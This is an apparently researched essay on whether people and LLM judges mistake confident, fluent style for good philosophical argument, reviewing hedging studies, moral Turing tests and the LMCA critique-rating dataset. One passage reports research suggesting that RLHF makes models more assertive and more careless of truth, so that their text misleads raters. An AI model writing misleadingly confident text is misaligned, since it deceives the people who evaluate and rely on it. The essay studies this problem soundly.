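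Overconfidence is riskier when the audience can discover mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that a confident witness lost more credibility than a hesitant one once people learned that each had made an error. Such discoveries are rare in philosophy. No later event will show that an essay was wrong about free will, so its author can be overconfident with little risk of losing credibility.

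The link between certainty and knowledge is weaker still in text from a language model, because a user can change the model's tone with a single instruction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. They told the models to be authoritative and persuasive, "as if you are very knowledgeable", in some answers, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers, who could consult Google or Wikipedia, then looked for errors, and the three researchers checked 300 of the answers more carefully.

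The crowdworkers reported factual errors least often in the assertive answers, where the researchers reported them most often (2.2% of answers against 24.6%). With no instruction about tone, the figures were 4.3% and 20.3%. The gap was smallest for the cautious answers, at 7.1% and 12.5%. Hosking and colleagues varied the complexity of the language in the same way, but this made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

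This is weaker evidence than a rewrite test would give, because the instructions changed what the answers said as well as how they said it. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Models told to be cautious also refused to answer more often, and Hosking and colleagues left those refusals out of the figures above. The researchers' own error rates come from only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on assertive answers is too large to be explained by chance.

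Crowdworkers may have formed a general impression of each answer and then let it guide their search for errors. In another test, Hosking and colleagues paired some questions with answers to different questions. The crowdworkers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them. The instructions had told them to judge factual accuracy separately from relevance. A philosophy grader who likes how an essay sounds could similarly give it a better mark for validity.

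Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), so training models on such ratings could make them more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's models at the same level of quality, but the models also differed in other ways. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported that RLHF increased several kinds of disregard for truth in model output, including empty rhetoric. If so, feedback from people who mistake tone for substance may be training models to write text that misleads people in the same way.

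### What an expression of doubt costs

LLM judges react to doubt more than to confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) took answers to trivia-style questions and made two new versions of each, one with an added phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges were given the correct answer and only had to say whether each version matched it. They accepted the following shares of 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

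| Judge | Plain answer | With a confident phrase | With an expression of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Confident phrases did not help an answer, and most judges slightly preferred the plain version. With these judges, an answer therefore tends to do best when it states its claim without saying how certain it is. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, rejected many more correct answers when they expressed doubt, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more. The wording of some phrases may partly explain the rejections. For example, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" sounds like the start of a refusal, and a judge might treat it as one.

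People hardly reacted to the added phrases. Lee and colleagues gave 100 answers in each version to three people, whose accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the doubtful one. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' results, because their crowdworkers, who missed errors in assertive text, had to find out the facts for themselves, while Lee and colleagues' participants had the correct answer to compare with. A philosophy grader can't look up the right answer, so the crowdworkers are probably the better guide to how people respond to confident philosophy.

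The same contrast appears among the LLM judges. With the answer key, Llama 3 70B accepted correct answers only 3 percentage points less often when they expressed doubt. When it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer without the key, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0% if the correct answer expressed doubt. The effect was largest when Llama compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's answers to the same instructions, where both could be right or both wrong. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons at first, but only 22.8% after the researchers added doubt to its answers alone.

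These tests differed in many ways, so the missing key may not explain the whole difference in results. But the last test most resembles a comparison of two philosophical essays, and in that test the tone of the answers outweighed the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024. More recently, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) reported in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that confidence cues still changed LLM judges' choices between summaries, even when the summaries were identical. The cues also changed the judges' explanations, so an evaluator can't rule out a bias towards confidence just because a judge's reasons don't mention tone. Summaries have a source text to check against, which most philosophical essays lack.

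### "This refutes physicalism"

The phrases that Lee and colleagues added left the answer as correct as before. But a qualification can also be part of the claim, like the "potentially" in the earlier example about AI agents that remember everything. An argument about consciousness shows why a judge shouldn't penalise a qualification of this kind. Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Some philosophers, most famously David Chalmers, argue against it by imagining a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. The argument has three premises:

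1. We can conceive of a zombie.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible.
3. If a zombie is possible, physicalism is false.

Suppose two essays present equally well the premise that zombies are conceivable. The first concludes, "This refutes physicalism." The second concludes, "This refutes physicalism only if conceivability entails possibility." The second sounds less confident, but it includes the premise that many physicalists reject. These physicalists point out that someone who knows no chemistry can apparently conceive of water that isn't H₂O, although most philosophers think such water is impossible. Zombies might likewise be conceivable but impossible.

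The second conclusion is also much more likely to be true. Let R mean that the argument refutes physicalism, and E that conceivability entails possibility. The argument depends on E, so R cannot be true if E is false. It follows that

P(R) ≤ P(E), but P(R → E) = 1 − P(R and not E) = 1.

A reader who thinks E has a 40% chance of being true should give the first conclusion a probability of at most 40% and the second a probability of 100%. A judge that marks the second essay down for sounding unsure penalises it for being accurate.

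The first essay is not better for claiming more than the second, because it relies on E without defending or even mentioning it. A conditional is easy to get right, and an essay that only listed what would follow from various assumptions would be safe but dull. But that would be a good reason to prefer a third essay that argued for E and then concluded that physicalism is false.

Some hedges deserve a lower mark. "It could perhaps be argued that this may in some sense pose a challenge to physicalism" is so vague that it is hard to say what would make it true or count against it. It would lose marks for clarity under Cooper and colleagues' rubric. The hedge "only if conceivability entails possibility" is clearer because the reader can see exactly which assumption to dispute.

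Lee and colleagues' results don't show whether LLM judges confuse the two kinds of hedge, because the phrases in the study expressed a state of mind rather than a condition. An evaluator could check by running a separate rewrite test for each kind. Adding "I'm not certain, but I think" before the second essay's conclusion should barely change the mark. Deleting "only if conceivability entails possibility" should lower it, because the essay would then claim more than its argument supports.

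## What have people rated highly in philosophy written by AI systems?

In blind comparisons, people have often preferred short pieces of moral reasoning by language models to pieces by students, members of the public and a newspaper's ethics columnist. None of these experiments included a rewrite test, so they can't show how much of the preference is due to style, but some of the results are hard to explain by style alone.

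What the researchers asked also matters. A reader may be unable to tell which of two passages a model wrote and have no preference between them. Or she may prefer the model's passage because she agrees with its conclusion or likes its tone, even though she thinks the other is better argued. Only a judgement that the model's argument is better bears directly on the quality of its philosophy.

### Mistaking a model for Daniel Dennett

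Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether people could tell a model's answers from those of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on Dennett's writings, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. The model answered each question four times, and participants had to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

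To control for length, the researchers discarded answers that were much shorter than Dennett's and cut longer ones to roughly the length of his, at the end of a sentence. They also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform, but did not otherwise select the answers for quality.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out Dennett's answer 51% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary participants, who had to find the answer by an "actual human philosopher", scored close to chance.

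The extra training taught the model to write like Dennett, and the participants judged which answer was his, not which was best argued. An expert could choose a weak answer because it sounded like Dennett, or reject a strong one because it didn't. Matching the answers for length removed one superficial clue, but style was still a large part of what the participants judged.

### Better than the students' answers, and longer

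Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked people which text they preferred. For each of ten actions, 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why it was or wasn't wrong. The actions included holding a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked the best student passage for each action, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first answer to the same question. 286 US adults, who did not know that a model had written any of the passages, compared each pair on ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more intelligent.

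A participant's score on each question could range from −10, for choosing GPT-4 in every pair, to +10, for always choosing the student. The median score over all the questions was −1.40, so the typical participant favoured GPT-4 by only one or two pairs in ten. GPT-4 did best on intelligence (a mean of −2.96), rationality (−2.40) and agreement (−2.10), but participants did not find it clearly more compassionate or less biased. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = −0.64), but this measures how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, not how strongly.

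GPT-4's answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to use at most 600 characters. Its passages still averaged 405 characters, 25% more than the students' 324, although the longest passage was a student's. The researchers varied the line spacing to disguise the difference, but 70% of participants later listed length among the differences they had noticed, and the same share listed word choice. They said this only after learning that a model had written half of the passages, so some may have been looking for an explanation in hindsight.

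The researchers also corrected the grammar and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which had opened almost all of GPT-4's answers. Participants therefore read more assertive answers than GPT-4 had written.

It is hard to tell whether someone who preferred GPT-4's passage about the gunman to the student's was responding to its style or its argument. The student wrote that the gunman had hurt an innocent man, "whether or not he pulled the trigger", and had robbed "a hard-working person" to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the threat violated the passerby's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate "a cycle of addiction and harm". GPT-4's vocabulary is more formal, and its argument is arguably better. It explains why a threat is wrong even if it injures nobody, while the student adds a detail about the victim that is not in the scenario.

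Swapping the styles of the two answers would test whether participants were responding to the wording or the reasons. The student's first reason could become "The act is wrong because it inflicts serious harm on an innocent individual, regardless of whether the weapon is discharged." GPT-4's could become "He threatened to kill a man, and people have a right to be safe." If participants preferred the formal wording whichever reasons it expressed, style would be the better explanation.

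One result suggests that the content mattered. GPT-4's advantage was larger for actions that harmed someone (a median of −0.90 on a scale from −5 to +5) than for breaches of convention (−0.40). If people had simply preferred longer, more polished text, the advantage should have been about equal for both, unless GPT-4's passages about harm also differed most in style. The title of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the advantage to style, but the abstract only restates the original experiment and its results.

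Aharoni and colleagues also found that people could prefer GPT-4's passages without suspecting that an AI wrote them. Before the researchers mentioned AI, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the text. After learning this, 80% correctly identified GPT-4's passage in more than half of the pairs.

### GPT-4 in the voice of a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times's advice column "The Ethicist". This is a harder test than a comparison with a few sentences by an undergraduate. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance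 did not differ significantly.

Scientific American quotes the preprint's conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers only to *perceived* expertise, a weaker claim that is closer to what such ratings can support. The confidence heuristic may have influenced the ratings, and any difference between GPT-4o's prose and Appiah's could also have helped GPT-4o.

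Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove that difference. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before asking for its advice on 20 other dilemmas from his column. All 20 had appeared after the model's release, so it could not have learned Appiah's replies. They point out that some of Dillion and colleagues' dilemmas dated from the period covered by GPT-4o's training data.

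Some participants in the pilot study rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, so there was no clear difference. Others saw advice from both and chose the more useful, picking GPT-4's 57% of the time.

Tripathi and colleagues' finding that side-by-side comparison makes LLM judges more sensitive to style might suggest a similar explanation here. But the two results are compatible without it. If both sets of ratings follow normal distributions with the same spread, the chance that a randomly chosen reply by GPT-4 is rated above one by Appiah is

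P = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The upper end of the interval corresponds to d = 0.30, which gives a probability of 58%. GPT-4's advice may simply have been slightly more useful on average, with too few separate ratings to reveal it.

The preference for GPT-4 was clearest among the 100 members of the public, who chose its advice 59.6% of the time. MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose it 55.5% of the time. Only 11 of these experts chose between the pieces of advice, so their true preference for GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 75%.

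A model can learn some of a columnist's vocabulary and layout from a single example, but its replies may still differ from his in length and confidence. The participants also judged usefulness, and someone with a dilemma may find a clear instruction more useful than a careful account of why the dilemma is difficult, even if the account is better philosophy.

### Asking about the reasoning directly

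In two experiments reported in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), each with almost 600 raters, people compared responses to moral scenarios. They judged separately which response was better at identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, drawing a conclusion and recognising what further information might matter.

The models and the human respondents answered the same questions, naming up to five features and giving each a weight. This limited differences in layout, but the researchers did not match the responses for length. They also picked the best human response to each scenario partly for having the most extensive justifications, so any length bias may have helped the humans too.

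The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. The second used 12 new ones that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, such as the colour of a hospital's walls. Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score β so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The table gives the models' scores for identifying relevant features. The score of human respondents without philosophical training is set to 0, and the number in brackets is the model's implied chance of beating one of them.

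| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

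The models received the same instructions in both experiments, so their prose was presumably about as polished in the second, yet they lost their lead. This suggests that raters noticed when a model picked out the wrong features, rather than simply rewarding polish. The comparison was not controlled, however, because the second experiment also used new human responses and mostly British raters, whereas most raters in the first lived in the US or Canada.

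The models had little advantage on the questions closest to "which argument is better?" In the first experiment, only GPT-4o beat the human respondents at giving reasons (54%), and only Llama beat them at reaching clear conclusions (55%). In the second, no model differed significantly from the human respondents on either question. The models' largest leads in the first experiment were in identifying features and missing information. A fuller answer legitimately does better on those questions, though it may also benefit from length bias.

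The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did not score significantly higher than the other human respondents on any question. Philosophical training may not help much with everyday dilemmas, or the raters, who had no such training, may have been unable to tell well-argued responses from ones that were only well written. Kilov and colleagues accept that style may have influenced the ratings, and they suggest that future studies have a language model rephrase the human responses, or have people rephrase the models' responses.

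### When readers suspect a machine

These experiments mostly concealed which texts came from a model, because knowing the source can change people's preferences. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, which had 642 participants, people preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 53.7% of the time when the researchers hid the sources, but 46.8% of the time when the same advice was labeled with its source.

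Readers may still guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text when its label is removed. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios, each with a short justification, from 30 people and two early GPT-3.5 models. Another 153 people then guessed whether a person or a machine had written each response, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the machine responses came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one.

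Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced participants' guesses about whether a machine had written a text. Garcia and colleagues found that such features did not affect agreement directly, but participants agreed less with text they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was. A style cue can therefore lower agreement with a model's text by leading readers to believe a machine wrote it. A philosopher who recognises typical chatbot prose might mark an essay down for the same reason.

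In scenarios like the footbridge case, participants still agreed more with the models' responses than with the human ones (d = 0.49). This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the measure of agreement combined the yes-or-no verdict with the justification. The newer model endorsed sacrificing one person for several less often than the human respondents did, and participants may have agreed with it because they shared its verdict. The preference was statistically significant only for the newer model.

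### A competition judged by philosophers

The newest model in these experiments dates from early 2025, and none of the texts was a full-length philosophical essay. The AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, will have professional philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, judge whole essays by more recent systems. Entrants may submit up to three original, primarily AI-generated essays on any philosophical topic, along with a report on how they produced them. Submissions close on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

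Professional philosophers should be better than the public at noticing a missing step in an argument. Every essay is mainly the work of AI, so a general suspicion of machine-written text should affect the entries more evenly. But the call for essays mentions neither a word limit nor blind judging, and without a limit, length bias could affect the ranking.

Entrants' reports on how they produced their essays could also affect the marks. The committee has a separate $5,000 to award for creative methods, so the judges will presumably read these reports at some point. A judge who reads about many rounds of drafting and criticism before reading the essay might find the essay more rigorous as a result. Judges could avoid this by ranking the essays before opening the reports.

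All the entries are AI-generated, so the ranking won't show how the winner compares with good human philosophy. If the organisers publish the essays, other philosophers could better test the influence of style by judging shortened, plainly worded versions that keep every premise and reply, and seeing whether the same essays rank highest.

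## Do LLM judges overrate weak philosophical arguments?

At least one LLM judge has overrated weak arguments by a wide margin. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an open model from Alibaba gave an average score of 0.68 to 100 critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. It overrated weak critiques by language models more than weak critiques by people, as one would expect if fluent, confident prose raised its scores. But its scores barely changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the prose may not be the reason. Unlike most of the evidence on LLM judges so far, this result comes from philosophy and closely related subjects.

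### How experts marked the critiques

The critiques come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues built. Their 2025 paper reported results for 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models. The edition they released in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The positions range from single lines to essays of many pages, on topics including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

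Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rated nearly all the critiques, and several colleagues independently rated some of the same ones. Rating one critique took at least several minutes, and sometimes over half an hour, according to the announcement of an early version, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

The two most important criteria in the rubric are centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false. Suppose a position rests on two independent considerations, each with a 50% chance of being right, and either would be enough to make its conclusion true. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique of the first consideration could at most lower this to 50%, a loss of one third, so its centrality is about 0.33. Strength is how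 far the critique succeeds against the claims it attacks. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, a reader who began fully convinced should end up 75% convinced.

Raters often disagreed about how to divide a critique's merits between centrality and strength, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product of the two ratings. Raters also score correctness (the share of the critique's claims that are true), clarity, "dead weight" (the share of the text that contributes nothing) and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. The overall mark starts from the product of centrality and strength, which raters adjust for insight, clarity, errors and filler. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the critique rambles and is full of mistakes.

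A judge that follows this rubric should give somewhat higher marks to longer critiques that try more objections, and this would not be a length bias. A critic who makes one good objection and nine bad ones generally gets the same product as one who makes only the good objection, so each further objection is another chance to score. The bad objections lower the mark for correctness, but not enough to cancel this advantage.

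### Measuring agreement with the experts

To test an LLM judge, Cooper and colleagues check whether it puts critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert does. They count a mistake as worse when the expert saw a bigger difference between the critiques. If the expert gives critique i a higher overall mark than critique j, so that r_i > r_j, the judge's loss on the pair is

- 0 if it also rates i higher,
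- (r_i − r_j)/2 if it rates them equally,
- r_i − r_j if it rates j higher.

When a judge prefers the critique that the expert rated lower, the loss is the difference between the two expert ratings. Preferring a critique rated 0.43 to one rated 0.45 gives a loss of 0.02, while preferring one rated 0.05 to one rated 0.95 gives a loss of 0.90. The weighted ranking error is the average of these losses over all pairs for a position, and then over positions.

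On the 2025 edition, random marks had an error of 0.173. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an error of 0.080 (95% confidence interval ±0.016), compared with 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.146 for GPT-4o. Random marking gets half of the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5 got roughly 23% wrong when larger differences count more heavily.

Ranking error can't detect a judge that overrates everything. If a judge raised every mark halfway towards 1, the order of the critiques would stay the same, and so would the ranking error. The models' absolute marks in the 2025 study were inaccurate. The experts' overall marks averaged just over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a grader who gave every critique that average. Some of this error may have come from marks that were too extreme in both directions, so the error doesn't prove that the models were too generous.

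Cooper and colleagues also measure how far apart two sets of marks are. Half of the measure is the gap between the overall marks, and the other half combines the gaps on the remaining criteria, with the most weight on the product of centrality and strength. On 209 critiques that both researchers rated, Caspar Oesterheld's marks differed from Cooper's first marks by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters, who each marked more than 100 of Cooper's critiques, differed from her by 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. The other experts therefore agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, but they were far from unanimous.

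Four researchers rated the same 52 critiques, two more rated some of them, and the group then discussed the results for seven to eight hours. They agreed much more afterwards. Each person's marks differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's marks differed from that average by 0.169, but the comparison favours the people because their marks went into the average and GPT-5's did not. Most of the large disagreements came from reading the position or the critique differently, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs.

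In the August 2026 edition, the main LMCA score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall marks and the average of the experts' marks, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' marks contain errors. If those errors are independent of quality, squaring the maximum correlation gives the share of variation in the experts' average marks that reflects quality. That share would be about 72% (0.85² ≈ 0.72), and the rest would be noise. Like the ranking error, a correlation can't show that a judge's marks are all too high by the same amount.

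LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes equally from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent and from multiple-choice questions on decision theory. In the consistency test, for example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Of the models that Cooper and colleagues had tested by 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the whole index, with 73.6 (±2.1) against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The best models on LMCA alone were still well below 85. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that scores will start to approach that ceiling around August 2027.

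### The beliefs of Aunt Dahlia

Averages don't reveal what kind of weak argument a judge overrates. One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes concerned an argument about the is/ought gap, the supposed impossibility of deriving a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. The position claims to bridge the gap as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
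2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Dahlia believes, and anyone can accept that she believes it without thinking Bertie ought to do anything. In the same way, a historian can report that Aristotle defended slavery without defending it herself.

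Opus 4 gave the critique a score of 0.9. In its written reasoning, it noted that the premise describes a belief but then concluded that the belief's content "smuggles in" a moral claim. It also called this a well-known fallacy and praised the critique's precision.

A better critique of the same argument attacks the second premise. The conclusion follows only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia believes they ought to do, and that implication is itself a moral claim. The experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

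Style probably doesn't explain Opus 4's mistake. Both critiques begin with the same sentence and use plain language. The bad one has 28 words and the good one more than three times as many, so a bias towards longer text would have lowered the bad critique's mark. A more likely cause is that the bad critique resembles a good objection. Arguments that claim to cross the is/ought gap often do hide a moral premise, and Opus 4 may have responded to the form of the objection without checking whether it fitted this case.

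Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some rated examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered Opus 4's ranking error slightly, from 0.099 to 0.094, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

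### What an untrained judge made of bad critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides the best evidence on whether judges mark AI-written critiques more generously, though its main purpose was to find out whether the experts' marks could make a model a better judge. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, Alibaba's open model, mark each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning first. The final mark was an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability Qwen assigned to each. For example, if Qwen gave 9 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the mark would be 8.6.

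They then trained Qwen to assign more probability to digits close to the expert's mark. They repeated this with five different splits of the critiques into training and test sets. For one of the test sets, they reported how Qwen marked the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the weak critiques | Number | Untrained Qwen: average mark | Untrained Qwen: share given 0.9 or more | Trained Qwen: share given 0.9 or more |
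|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Untrained Qwen greatly overrated weak critiques by both people and AI systems. A mark of 0.62 is a serious error for a critique that barely weakens its target, and the style of AI prose can't explain that error when a person wrote the critique. Authorship had a smaller effect, changing the average mark by 0.10, although the gap was larger among the highest marks.

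That difference is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to 17 of the 58 model-written critiques and 4 of the 42 human-written ones. The standard error of the gap between the two shares is

√(0.293 × 0.707/58 + 0.095 × 0.905/42) ≈ 0.075,

which gives a gap of 20 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 35. A method better suited to such small counts gives 4 to 34. The gap is thus probably real for critiques like these, but it could be small. Both calculations treat the critiques as independent, although several may attack the same position, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The results also come from only one of the five test sets.

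Trained Qwen gave none of the 100 weak critiques a mark of 0.9 or more. With so few critiques, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The experts' marks are also low on average, so Qwen could have avoided these errors by marking everything lower, without learning to recognise bad arguments.

But training also made Qwen better at ranking critiques, which lowering every mark by the same amount couldn't have done. Its ranking error fell on all five test sets. On average, training closed about half the gap between untrained Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, which was still the better judge. In a small preliminary test, Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it reasoned before marking and 0.065 when it didn't, compared with 0.100 and 0.108 for untrained Qwen.

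### Is the prose to blame?

The researchers suggest that untrained Qwen may have treated fluency or confidence as signs of a good critique. If so, it would overrate weak critiques by language models more often, because those are usually fluent and confident.

They also offer an explanation unrelated to style. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with language models and had their best LLM judges mark them. They then chose critiques on which the judges disagreed and others that the judges rated highly, some undeservedly. The weak model-written critiques in LMCA are therefore partly a selection of those that LLM judges tend to overrate.

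An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that LLM judges overrate 10% of weak critiques, whoever wrote them. Researchers generate 1,000 weak critiques with a language model, and the judges overrate 100 of them. The researchers keep 40 of those 100, because they make good test cases, and 100 of the other 900. The judges then overrate 29% of the 140 model-written critiques in the collection, but still only 10% of the human-written ones. These percentages match those in the Qwen study, even though the judges in this example have no bias towards style.

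The real effect of the selection was probably weaker, because Cooper and colleagues didn't choose the critiques to fool Qwen 3.6 in particular. The selection matters only to the extent that Qwen makes the same mistakes as the judges they used. But language models may well share many mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text.

The researchers also tested the effect of wording more directly, by having Qwen mark reworded versions of the critiques. Even before training, these marks were extremely close to those for the originals.

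How strongly this counts against style depends on who reworded the critiques and how. The researchers describe the changes as substantial but superficial, and they don't specify who made them or in what style. If a language model reworded everything in its usual prose, the weak model-written critiques would have stayed about as fluent, so their stable marks would be little evidence about fluency. But the critiques by people would have become more polished, and their marks should have risen if polish raises marks. If people reworded everything in plain language, the model-written critiques should instead have lost marks. Either way, one group's style would have changed, so the unchanged marks are some evidence against style as the main cause, unless the paraphrases preserved each critique's original polish and confidence.

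A more informative test would swap the styles of the human and language-model critiques, as one could with the moral explanations by GPT-4 and the students. If prose caused the gap, Qwen should then overrate the human critiques more often than the language models' ones. If it still overrated the language models' critiques more often, the cause would lie in their arguments or in how Cooper and colleagues selected the critiques.

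There is some reason to suspect that judges overrate weak arguments by reading better ones into them. Cooper and colleagues found that critiques by language models sometimes made a correct point, apparently by accident, but the next few sentences showed that the model hadn't understood it. They also found it easy to read a simple, obvious point into a vague critique. A judge that completes a half-made objection would give it too high a mark, and would still do so if the objection were paraphrased but left just as vague.

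### The critiques in Mandarin

The researchers also translated the critiques into Mandarin and had Qwen mark them again. Its marks were generally similar to those it gave the English versions, although they varied more than its marks for the paraphrases. The similarity makes it less likely that the marks depended on particular English phrases.

The benefits of training carried over less reliably to the Mandarin critiques. Trained Qwen ranked them better than untrained Qwen in three of the five test sets, but worse in the other two. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. In the main experiment, Qwen went through the training critiques three times (three "epochs"). When they trained it for twelve epochs on the fourth division of the data, its ranking error fell much further in both languages.

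| Training | Ranking error in English | Ranking error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

With twelve epochs, Qwen did almost as well in Mandarin as in English, even though it had trained on fewer critiques (262 instead of 343). But this was on the fourth division, where three epochs had already lowered the Mandarin error from 0.0980 to 0.0835. Longer training might also help on the two divisions where training had failed, but the researchers would have to repeat the experiment on those divisions to find out.

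Translation also preserves much of a text's style. A confident critique will usually still sound confident in Mandarin, and one that is long for its subject will still be long. The results are therefore better evidence against reliance on memorised phrases than against a preference for length or certainty.

### When length predicts quality

Length matters especially in LMCA because of who wrote the critiques. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, and that critiques by language models are disproportionately weak. Their own critiques also have a distinctive style. They suspect that a judge could do well on the dataset by recognising these differences, without understanding the arguments.

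The expert might rate a long critique of a position, written by a researcher, at 0.9, and two short critiques of equal length at 0.2 and 0.1. A program that only counts words would rank the long critique first and the other two equal. It would lose nothing on the two comparisons with the long critique and 0.05 on the comparison between the short ones, an average loss of about 0.017. Random marks would lose 0.267 on average. The program would also rank the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia correctly, because the good one is longer.

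For most purposes, a length bias could therefore make a judge look better on LMCA than it is. This makes the effects of training harder to interpret, though it doesn't explain why Qwen overrated weak critiques before it was trained on the dataset. Qwen may have learned to recognise bad arguments, or it may have learned to give low marks to critiques that resemble a chatbot's and high marks to those that resemble the researchers' own. The paraphrases make the second explanation less likely, because the improvement persisted when the wording changed. But a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original, and it makes the same number of points in the same order, so Qwen could still have relied on those features.

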